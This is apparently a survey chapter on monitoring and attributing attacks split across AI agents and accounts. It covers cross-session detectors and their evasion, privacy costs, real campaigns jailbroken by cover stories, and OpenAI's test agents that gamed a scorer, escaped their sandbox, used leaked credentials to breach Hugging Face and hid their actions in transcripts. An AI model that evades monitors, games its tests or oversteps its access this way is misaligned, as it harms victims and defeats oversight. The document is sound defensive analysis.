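A monitor can also track what a customer has obtained rather than requested. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose that experts write a checklist for each known kind of attack, listing the components an attacker would need. A language model reads the assistant's answers in each session and ticks the components they contain. The system combines the ticks from all of a user's sessions and flags the user once a set fraction of any checklist is ticked.

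In 336 test cases, this method caught 75.0 percent of attacks, compared with 44.6 percent for a monitor that looked at single sessions, and about 95 percent of its alarms were correct. Repeating a request adds nothing to the inventory, so an attacker gains little by flooding the record with duplicates. However, the inventory never shrinks, and a security firm that used a service for years would presumably match many of its items through legitimate work. The method also depends on experts having foreseen the attack.

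Magnet assumes that the attacker uses one account. It would suit the middle version of the customer-list theft, in which sixteen workers share an account, but if each worker had its own account, each inventory would be nearly empty. Isak and Dressman suggest grouping users by payment method, device or internet address instead, which would require first working out which accounts belong together.

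Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, tried to link sessions by habits. Despite the title, their task is linking, since they never ask who the attacker is. They imagined a company whose agents all communicate through one gateway, and an outsider who attacks several of them at different times. For each session, the gateway records the order of the agent's tool calls, the gaps between them and the writing style of the prompt. The similarity of two sessions s and s′ is a weighted sum,

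K(s, s′) = w₁ × tool similarity + w₂ × timing similarity + w₃ × style similarity.

On the researchers' calibration data, the best weights were 0.6, 0 and 0.4, so timing contributed nothing. The score ranked a random pair of sessions from one campaign above a random unrelated pair 82 percent of the time. Comparing sessions by the suspicion scores of ordinary detectors achieved 52 percent at best, barely better than chance, so a detector can be good at judging individual sessions and still be useless for linking them.

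Much of the 82 percent came from writing style, which the researchers had assigned to their simulated attackers. When they gave each attacker two styles and let different attackers share a style, the figure fell to 59.9 percent. On this test, tool use alone scored 68.6 percent and style alone scored 27.1 percent, so style mostly pointed to the wrong pairs. An attacker who uses language models as workers can easily change the models' writing style, so tool use is the safer evidence.

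Even 82 percent would not be enough to search a provider's whole traffic. Sixteen malicious transcripts among 100,000 harmless ones make 120 true pairs out of about five billion. If only one unrelated pair in a thousand looked similar, the provider would have to examine five million false pairs. Park and colleagues therefore recommend using their score to rank sessions that another detector has already flagged, and having an analyst make the decision.

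Timing was worthless in that study but powerful in Khilar's, because Khilar looked at how accounts take turns. Suppose eight workers share forty accounts. Whenever one account falls idle, its worker soon starts a request on another, so the number of busy accounts stays remarkably steady. With forty independent customers, it would rise and fall much more. Khilar measures this with the ratio

R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances of the individual accounts.

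Let R be the variance of total activity divided by the sum of the individual accounts' variances. For independent accounts, R is 1. If each worker is busy a fraction p of the time and picks one of M accounts at random, R is (1 − p)/(1 − p/M). With p = 0.75 and forty accounts, R is about 0.25, so the variance of the total is about a quarter of what it would be if the accounts were independent.

The method works best when the provider already knows some of the accounts. Khilar's earlier detector, which compared the topics of requests, was nearly always right about the accounts it flagged but found only 12 to 31 percent of a campaign. Given a fifth of a group's accounts, the timing method could rank most of the rest above unrelated accounts within 20 minutes, for several common ways of dividing up requests. But it failed on a simulated group of agents that took a new account for each job, the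 arrangement closest to a distributed attack. An attacker who knows the method can also evade it. In Khilar's simulations, evasion slowed the attacker by roughly 40 percent if each account had a tight usage limit and there were few workers, and by almost nothing if the limits were loose.

Honest companies also share work among accounts, and the method links them just as readily. If honest groups outnumber malicious ones by ten to one, about nine in ten alarms based on timing alone will be for honest customers. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring*, Khilar also simulated an active test, in which the provider slows down suspected accounts at random times and watches whether their work moves to others. The test detected every campaign that moved its work this way, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82 to 98 percent of the time.

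### What comparing customers costs them

A cross-account monitor has to keep some of what customers write and compare it with what other people write later, whereas a standard monitor can discard a harmless transcript after scoring it. Liao and colleagues list the questions this raises, including consent, how long to keep the records and who may search them. They also warn that unrelated questions from innocent people can look like a harmful plan when combined. A customer might then be refused because of someone else's conversation and have no way to find out why.

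Anthropic's system Clio is one attempt to compare conversations while exposing less of their content (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model describe each remaining group. Another model removes any description that still contains private information, and analysts see only the remaining descriptions. In a check based on 5,000 conversations, the researchers found no private data in these descriptions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

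Those protections make attackers harder to find. A rule that discards small groups could discard sixteen colluding accounts, and an investigator needs to know which accounts a description refers to. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum group size and the final audit, links the results back to accounts, and restricts access to a few authorised staff. The analysis excludes customers whose agreements forbid Anthropic from keeping their data.

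In this mode, Clio exposed a network of automated accounts that were producing keywords for search-engine spam. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically for being in a cluster, and staff banned these only after investigating how they worked together. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, so it might miss a small distributed attack even without the privacy limits.

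The protected mode has its own weaknesses. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing invented medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the person's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, with almost no wrong answers. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be, and described several defences it was exploring.

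In August 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers run studies with the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and reported that an external audit had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker like theirs. The dispute concerns published summaries, but a live monitor might also leak information because its refusals depend partly on what other customers have asked. An unexpected refusal could reveal that someone else has been working on something similar.

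### Attacks spread over several providers

A monitor inside one company cannot link accounts at another company. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect attackers to spread their steps over several models, vendors and platforms, leaving no single observer with enough data to detect them. They propose a common format for alerts about malicious agents, and an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange where model providers, cloud hosts and others would pool their signals. Their first recommendation for the exchange is that governments and companies draw up plans.

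In principle, providers could detect split attacks much more often by sharing very little data. In the numerical example, a provider that holds four of the sixteen steps has about a 37 percent chance of detecting the attack. If four such providers sent their totals to an exchange, the sum would be 4 standard deviations above normal, as it is for the undivided attack, and the chance of detection would return to 95 percent. The exchange would need only the four totals and a label for the target.

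The label is the difficult part because no provider knows beforehand which totals will matter. Each would have to report on every company its customers' agents touch, and that list is itself sensitive. Park and colleagues suggest that organisations share information using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the others.

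*BinaryShield* (2025) lets services within one organisation share information about attacks when privacy rules stop them from sharing prompts. A service converts a suspicious prompt into a short string of bits, its fingerprint, and shares that instead of the text. Similar prompts have similar fingerprints, so another service can recognise a variant of the same attack, and the design aims to prevent anyone from reconstructing the original prompt. This would work well against repeated jailbreaks but less well against a split task, because services share fingerprints only of prompts they already suspect, and the parts of a split task may never look suspicious. To catch those, services would have to share fingerprints of ordinary requests too, which would weaken privacy much more.

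## What recorded campaigns did

Researchers built most of the attackers described so far to test a defence. Criminals and spies have also divided work among AI agents, but mostly to get more done in less time. Among the best-documented break-ins, only a 2025 espionage campaign involved a clear attempt to make each part of the work look harmless, and its activity was still conspicuous.

### Harmless pieces and cover stories

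In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions and judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators' software split each attack into jobs, such as looking for weaknesses or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents as routine technical requests. According to Anthropic, each job looked legitimate on its own.

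The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. The operators would hardly have needed a cover story if every job had looked entirely harmless, so splitting the work probably hid less than it does in the best laboratory attacks. The published account doesn't show how much each method contributed.

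Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. The agents sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check their results. Anthropic says Claude coordinated the campaign as well as carrying out the tasks. If so, Anthropic's own records contained much of the plan.

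At their busiest, the agents made thousands of requests, several per second, and Anthropic says it detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. Its staff then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as they found them, so they connected much of the evidence only after the first detection. Anthropic did not publish the number of accounts or agents, or any internet addresses or other technical traces that outsiders could check. It could see only what the group did with Claude.

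A few months later, an attacker who broke into Mexican government systems used a similar cover story but hid much less. The security start-up Gambit Security dates the campaign to late December 2025 through mid-February 2026. According to the press report Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, the attacker asked Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker and find weaknesses in government networks. Claude warned the attacker at first but later ran thousands of commands. SC Media adds that the attacker posed as a bug hunter and that Claude objected when asked to delete logs. A standard monitor would have had plenty of evidence in these conversations without comparing accounts.

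The attacker divided the work between two providers. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* lists figures that Gambit published in April. Claude handled about 75 percent of the remote commands, and the attacker used OpenAI's models to analyse data from 305 internal servers. Gambit recovered 1,088 prompts and counted 5,317 commands run by AI, or about five per prompt. Each company could see only part of the operation, since OpenAI could see the analysis but not the commands that Claude had run. The attacker may have split the work simply because they preferred a different model for each job.

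Gambit's researchers found the campaign when they came across the attacker's publicly visible conversations with Claude (Claims Journal, *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data*, 2026). Anthropic then investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, apparently in response to Gambit's discovery.

Several basic facts remain in dispute. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) attributes the theft of 195 million records to one person, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group. Gambit counted nine government bodies in April, while ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) gave at least ten in March, including a financial institution. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Their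 denials don't settle the matter, because government bodies have reasons to deny a breach.

A less successful attacker came closer to giving one provider only harmless work. Unit 42, the threat intelligence arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a campaign in which an agent called Hermes looked for ways into its targets. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* reports that the attacker used DeepSeek's AI for part of the work and Claude Code to test connections and check proxies, and that there were signs of two other coding agents. Checking connections is routine, so Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, might have had little reason to object. The attacker tried more than 460 targets, and Unit 42 could confirm only three successes.

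### Several agents in one network

Agents can also divide up the victim's network. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a ransom attack that Unit 42 investigated. One human attacker directed several agents at one company, each at a different layer of its defences. The attacker got in through a publicly reachable interface. Agents then mapped the internal systems, searched the company's source code, took powerful credentials, started unauthorised jobs on the system that builds its software, and obtained master keys to its cloud AI services.

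All of this took less than ten hours, while Cruz and colleagues estimate that human teams would normally need about two weeks. The attacker used familiar techniques, more than fifty as counted by a standard catalogue, and no previously unknown software flaw. The attacker also had an agent leave behind an 80-page report for the victim on the victim's security weaknesses.

Part of the evidence for the agents' role comes from the attacker, who said during the ransom negotiations that they had used leading AI models. An extortionist has reason to exaggerate, because a frightened victim may pay sooner. But the investigators also found parallel calls to several AI agents, scripts that they were confident a model had written, and structured text files that passed information between agents and sessions. Such files also help investigators show that the separate pieces belong to one attack.

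### Hundreds of targets at once

The largest recent campaigns used Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. An operator gives it a starting point and a goal. The agents post each discovery to a shared board, where all agents on the project can read it along with any hints from the operator. They use this information to decide what to try next. Unlike the orchestrator in Brown and colleagues' experiment, Cairn makes no particular effort to hide the goal from the agents.

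After other researchers discovered Cairn on a criminal's server, Snorre Fagerland investigated it for the security company NorForge. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes more than twenty probably malicious web-based control panels that their operators had left open to anyone on the internet. Fagerland linked many of them by their targets, language and instructions, and attributed fourteen, with over 1,100 attack projects, to one Chinese-speaking group. Automation appeared to feed the group new tasks. He has high confidence that this cluster of panels is malicious, but calls the link between them only "likely".

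An independent Reuters investigation of the same activity, carried in BNN Bloomberg's *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), attributes break-ins at more than 100 companies to one hacker, including the manufacturers Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins. According to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026), the campaign began on September 25 and targeted more than 1,200 sites, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. That was about fifty sites a day until Reuters published on October 19. This count of sites is separate from NorForge's count of projects.

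Projects that reached their goal took just under 23 hours on average. Fagerland estimated that the whole campaign spent about $5,000 on AI models, and that each successful break-in cost $50. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) explains that the $50 figure combines about $5 per project with a success rate of about 10 percent. NorForge acknowledges considerable uncertainty, since the panels didn't show how much the agents had used the models. If the estimates are roughly right, a provider that watched only for heavy spending would have had little reason to notice any single project.

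The number of successful break-ins is also uncertain, because it appears to rest largely on what the agents recorded in the panels, and the agents in the espionage campaign often overstated their results. NorForge confirmed one claimed intrusion, at a seller of hardware parts, by reaching the access tool the attacker had left there. SharkNinja said it had contained an intrusion on a separate product-support site. Deere took remedial action and found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by a supplier. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

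At least three other groups use Cairn for different purposes, according to Arghire's *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (2026), so finding the program in two attacks is weak evidence that the same people ran both. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes a campaign that looks more like espionage than theft from shops.

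*Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a much smaller campaign. Between August and September 2026, the attackers ran 25 Cairn operations against at least 19 organisations, and Unit 42 found unauthorised access or data retrieval at ten of them. The researchers could not match every operation to a target, so the figures don't give a success rate. Operations lasted from about 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. At a US teachers' union, Cairn's logs recorded access to more than a million member records, although this doesn't prove that the attackers copied them all.

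Unit 42 thinks one person or a small group probably ran the campaign. The operators used a Zhipu model in 13 operations, one DeepSeek model in eight, and another in four. These add up to the campaign's 25 operations, so the operators apparently didn't split any single attack among models. They got in through weaknesses such as default passwords and cloud services exposed to the internet, so they may not have needed a more elaborate setup.

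### From one human to one agent

Many attackers hardly split the work. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which people gained initial access and then handed the attack to an agent. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) summarises findings from more than ten such campaigns between July and September 2026, whose targets included governments, schools, manufacturers and hotels. A human chose the objective and made the main decisions, such as whether to attack a payment system. The agent explored the network, collected credentials and moved from machine to machine.

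In one attack, the agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands. In another, which lasted twelve days, it ran more than 8,000. The median gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds when a human was in control to 1.4 seconds after an agent took over. One agent used stolen credentials to move from a Linux server to a Windows server and, within half an hour, had placed files in more than forty locations so it could return later.

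The agents made little effort to hide. In every campaign, they organised their commands under headings, which a human intruder would be unlikely to do, and in more than half they left notes explaining their reasoning. These traces help defenders recognise an agent, but they are less useful for linking two attacks, because agents write new code for each job and many share the same habits.

### How the attackers divided the work

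The cases differ in what the attackers divided and in how investigators came to know about it.

| Campaign | Division of work | Pace | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | Jobs for separate Claude agents, with several accounts at one provider | Several requests a second at peak | The provider's records |
| Mexican agencies | Two providers, with most commands through one and data analysis through the other | About seven weeks | Conversations left in public view |
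| Ransom attack | Different parts of one victim's network | Under ten hours | Traces of the agents and the attacker's statements |
| Online shops, through Cairn | Many projects, run from fourteen panels | Just under 23 hours per success | Open control panels |
| Suspected espionage, through Cairn | Many operations, apparently with one model each | 20 minutes to over 50 hours | Cairn's logs and traces at the victims |
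| Campaigns of July to September 2026 | Hardly any, beyond a handover from human to agent | Median gap of 1.4 seconds | Commands on the victims' machines |

None of these campaigns is a confirmed example of the attack that Brown and colleagues tested, in which each worker had its own account and didn't know the aim. The espionage campaign comes closest because it used harmless-looking jobs and more than one account, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the operators split the jobs of a single intrusion across accounts. They may have used one account for each target, or opened new accounts only when they lost old ones.

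The two Cairn campaigns repeated whole attacks against many victims. Repeating an attack makes it no harder to detect, but spreads the evidence across victims. A company whose shop the agents broke into could not see the other 1,200 attempts.

### Slow and quiet, or fast and noisy

The recorded agent campaigns were mostly fast and noisy, unlike the slow, quiet password-guessing campaigns that Javed and Paxson studied. The Mexican breach lasted longest, about seven weeks, with a little over a hundred AI-run commands a day, but the attacker's open requests to Claude don't suggest an attempt to stay below a detection threshold.

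An attacker can also get past a monitor by finishing before anyone responds to the alarm. If a security analyst takes 30 minutes to look at an alert, an agent working at the average rate of the 140-minute attack would run about 170 commands in that time. A human at the median pace that Unit 42 measured would run about 75. Javed and Paxson's detector needed about a day to raise an alarm, so the ten-hour attack would have ended first. CyberScoop reported that Rubin, who heads Unit 42 and whose employer sells new defences, told reporters that existing ones "weren't necessarily built for or prepared for these machine-speed attacks".

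A noisy attack may also go unrecognized when several teams each see only part of it. In the ransom case, the agents targeted a public interface, source code, the build system and cloud keys. Many companies assign these to different teams, each with its own alerts. If four teams each notice something odd on the same afternoon, they may open separate investigations without realizing the problems are related, particularly if each team expects an intruder to need days to get from one system to the next.

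In the sixteen-step example, four teams each see four steps. In a quiet attack, where the steps are faint, each team has about a 37 percent chance of raising an alarm. In a noisy attack, where the steps are twice as conspicuous, that chance rises to 95 percent, and there is about an 82 percent chance that all four teams raise one. Detection is then fairly easy, but someone still has to recognise that the alarms come from the same attack. Pooling evidence of a noisy attack mainly helps the company see how far the intruder has got and shut down every route at once.

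Speed can help reveal an agent if the monitor measures it over the right period. The twelve-day campaign averaged about one command every two minutes, which would be unremarkable for a busy administrator. An agent's pace shows only in the gaps between commands within each burst of activity. Companies also run their own scripts and agents at similar speeds, so short gaps are much better for telling machines from people than for telling attackers from staff.

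Speed may also be a temporary clue, and defenders who rely on it alone could lose their evidence if attackers slow down. At the median human pace, that campaign's 8,000 commands would have taken about 53 hours, well within its twelve days. The attackers seem to have worked fast because it was convenient and nothing forced them to slow down.

### Which campaigns become known

The public record contains only campaigns that someone discovered, and noisy ones are easier to discover. If half of all campaigns were quiet, and investigators found 20 percent of the noisy ones but only 2 percent of the quiet ones, published cases would include ten noisy campaigns for every quiet one. The real detection rates are unknown, so the shortage of quiet, finely split attacks in the record is weak evidence that they are rare.

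Carelessness also makes discovery more likely. Gambit found the Mexican breach through publicly visible conversations, and NorForge found the shop campaign through panels that had no passwords. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on those panels, but he assumes that state-sponsored operators know how to secure their panels. His caution proved justified less than a month later, when Unit 42 published its account of Cairn operations that it linked, with moderate confidence, to intelligence collection connected to China.

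The known cases are a small sample. An online malware catalogue lists 37 labels for separate actors under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report alone. In November, EconoTimes reported that a Japanese-led investigation had flagged about 1,000 servers as suspected AI attack infrastructure, compared with about two dozen panels for NorForge. Some of those servers may be harmless.

Most of the reports come from companies that sell defences or AI models. Gambit published its research on the Mexican breach on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Unit 42 belongs to a company that sells security products. Google also sells security services, and *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), from its Threat Intelligence Group, includes guidance on "machine-speed intrusions". Anthropic used its espionage report to argue that defenders need models like Claude. All of these companies benefit if readers think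 attacks by AI agents are frequent, fast and hard to stop with older tools.

Some of the companies' findings deserve more trust than others. A security company has little to gain from reporting that an attacker tried 460 targets and got into three, or that humans still made the main decisions. Anthropic likewise gained little by admitting that Claude invented results for its operators. Claims about unprecedented speed or scale need more outside evidence. The shop campaign has the most outside evidence, because Reuters independently identified victims and asked them what had happened.

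## Attribution: who was behind it

Attributing an attack by AI agents can mean identifying the agent run that took a particular action, the account it used, the operator who started it, the company that developed the model, a state that sponsored the operator, or whoever is legally responsible for the damage. Evidence that settles one of these questions may leave another open. In the sixteen-step theft, a cloud host could show which customer rented the machine that received the stolen list, but if that customer paid with a stolen card, the account details could point to the wrong person. Even if the police found the right person, they might still not know whose model carried out the theft or who paid for it.

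The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, where each level has a different kind of answer.

| Level | Answer in the Hugging Face case | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent run | About 700 separate runs | Messages and transcripts that OpenAI kept |
| Account | Mostly accounts of outsiders whose credentials had leaked online | Both companies' investigations |
| Operator | OpenAI, which was testing its models | Credentials, a storage account and a server name that turned up on both sides |
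| Developer | Also OpenAI | OpenAI's own records |
| Legally answerable party | Undecided | A lawsuit in California |

The accounts belonged to people who had nothing to do with the attack, so an investigator who looked only at account names would have suspected the wrong people. According to OpenAI, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with other agents.

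### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and the system flagged the break-in from a combination of signals. In its first notice, on July 16, Hugging Face wrote that the software behind the swarm of sandboxes resembled a framework for security research. The company did not know which model was involved, but thought it could have been either a jailbroken hosted model or a downloadable one without restrictions.

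Neither was right. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing on its own machines with some safeguards switched off. Outsiders could hardly have suspected that model, because they didn't know it existed.

Hugging Face also couldn't tell from its records how many agents had taken part. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, which attributes about 17,600 actions to "the agent", as if there had been only one. A victim can't count the agents from the commands it receives, because one agent can send thousands and hundreds of agents can share a relay.

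### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials on an internal server. Staff traced the activity to a test of OpenAI's own models but saw no connection with Hugging Face.

The agents had been storing files in an account at another company that OpenAI doesn't name. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials found among those files and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because its intruder had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts this exchange from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

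OpenAI's report treats the matching credentials only as a sign that the two incidents might be the same. The storage account and server name that Hugging Face had also found were much stronger evidence. OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility for the agents on July 21.

Hugging Face would have found the server name alone hard to interpret. A company's name can appear in an attacker's traffic because the company is the source, is another victim, or owns machines that the attacker is using as a relay. OpenAI was all three, because its own agents had broken into a server it used to distribute software packages and had sent requests to the internet through that server.

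OpenAI had the agents' transcripts from the start, but until July 20 it had no reason to search them for an attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI's internal alarm had not gone off, the companies might have taken much longer to combine their evidence.

### Why the reports begin on different days

The published accounts give several start dates, mostly because each investigator was trying to date something different. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by staff of the safety group Redwood Research and of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

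| Date in 2026 | What happened | Account that starts here |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Agents first wrote a file to OpenAI's package server | OpenAI's table of events |
| June 26 | Agents gained administrator access to that server | The period that METR examined |
| July 8 | Agents regained internet access after OpenAI had rebuilt the server | OpenAI's account of the attack itself |
| July 9 | Agents began using a relay outside OpenAI | Hugging Face's recovered log |
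| July 11 | A Hugging Face server first gave up internal data | The intrusion in the narrow sense |

Hugging Face's log covers about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. But the company also wrote, in a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, that the intruder spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. The two figures are consistent if the shorter period starts with the first leak of internal data, which OpenAI dates to 04:38 on July 11.

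The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* support this reading. They include 4,914 actions on July 9 and 10, so at least 28 percent of the recovered actions came before the agents had taken anything from Hugging Face's servers. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions.

Two smaller discrepancies remain. OpenAI says that agents first ran their own code on the relay at 08:30 on July 9, six hours after Hugging Face's log begins. The relay was an application for evaluating code, and the log includes submissions to it, so the earliest entries are probably submissions that agents made before they took it over. OpenAI also dates the first entry on the agents' main message board to 16:01 on July 8, whereas METR gives about 23:00. METR says the agent discovered how to create folders there about seven hours before it used one to ask for help,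 so OpenAI seems to be counting the first folder and METR the first message.

An even earlier date is possible. On May 26, agents in an unrelated training task used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. The operator and victim were the same as in the July attack, but OpenAI found no evidence connecting the two, so this was apparently a separate incident.

### Seven hundred agents without a planner

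In ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, an agent must break into a practice program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had tasks that were impossible as set, and while looking for a way around them, these agents found they could leave messages for one another on the package server. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

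The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. So they wanted to know how the scorer worked, and some hoped to find out from private data on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings.

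Responsibility is hard to assign even at the level of individual runs. None of the agents had set out that week to attack Hugging Face. On July 9, the agent that had started the message board asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face. Another agent found some the next day, and on July 11 it discovered how to make a Hugging Face server reveal internal data. A third agent repeated the method and posted it for the rest. Hundreds then switched to the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined in. A fourth agent, which had managed to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, began assigning work to others.

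The accounts also differ on the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI said much the same in its July announcement. METR's team, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that learning about the scorer was the more important goal. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so their account may contain errors. Still, it suggests that a victim can correctly infer an intrusion's general purpose, here cheating on a test, but be wrong about what the intruder was looking for.

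No human planned the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes dangerous actions "that no human directed", and METR confirms that the agents' instructions limited them to the specified flaw. The attack nevertheless had many features of an operation designed to prevent attribution. It came from hundreds of agents, passed through a relay on another company's cloud, and used other people's accounts.

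An operation's use of many short-lived machines and borrowed accounts is poor evidence that anyone meant to avoid attribution. The agents in this case worked in separate sandboxes because OpenAI runs its tests that way. They used the relay because OpenAI's network blocked many direct connections, and because Hugging Face had rejected some requests from an OpenAI server as bot traffic. The relay hid OpenAI's address from the victim as a side effect. Many agents did try to disguise, in their own transcripts, what they had done, but in the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the scorer and not a human investigator.

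### Who has to answer for it

People made the decisions that allowed the attack. OpenAI's staff switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, gave some agents enough computing time to run for days, and restarted the tests on July 7 after agents had already broken into the package server once. Whether the company is legally responsible depends largely on what the law requires a defendant to have known.

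The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29. The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also wants a court order to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the complaint combines two California laws. One forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. The other, in force since January, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

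The newer law removes a defence, but the nonprofit presumably still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. The law also refers to harm to the plaintiff, and OpenAI may well contest whether the nonprofit was harmed, since the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not the nonprofit's.

US federal law raises the same difficulty. Prosecutors who use the main federal hacking law must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that experts disagree about what this means for hacks by AI agents. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, would not turn to that law as it stands. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment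 with a confession attached. His comparison assumes that the law should treat an agent's knowledge like an employee's, which is the point in dispute.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, makes an argument that doesn't need this assumption. He thinks the first company to which this happened could say it didn't know its agents might do it, but that after several incidents no company could. His argument applies better to later attacks than to the one in July, but OpenAI had some warning before July. It says that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, responders traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't have to stop.

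OpenAI says that the leaders of its incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. A court might therefore have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's, and whether knowing that agents were misbehaving on internal servers amounts to knowing that they might attack someone else. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic also regards liability for autonomous agents as an open legal question.

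### Tracing agents from outside

Other OpenAI agents left traces on public websites months before the July attack, and outsiders without access to the company's records tried to work out who ran them. Many of the traces were on the DSE Wiki, a nearly abandoned German site where agents shared test answers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names in six weeks. About 98.5 percent of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. This was weak evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, because many other companies also use Azure. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

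Researchers could then use the wiki as a reference for identifying other activity. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, examined the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. Agents that could not open a page directly had apparently been using the service to open it for them. The study, published by the AI research group Transluce, found tens of thousands of these requests. It also found three small attempts to hack providers of public data, none of which appears to have succeeded.

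The researchers link two of the attempts, on the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, to the wiki agents by shared targets, tactics and timing. One of the techniques for getting round access limits appeared in thousands of requests from mid-April, many for the same data sources that the wiki agents had sought, and its use collapsed on the same day as activity on the wiki. The researchers don't claim as direct a link for the third attempt, on a library at the University of New Mexico. They also don't show that any of these agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI was the operator in both cases.

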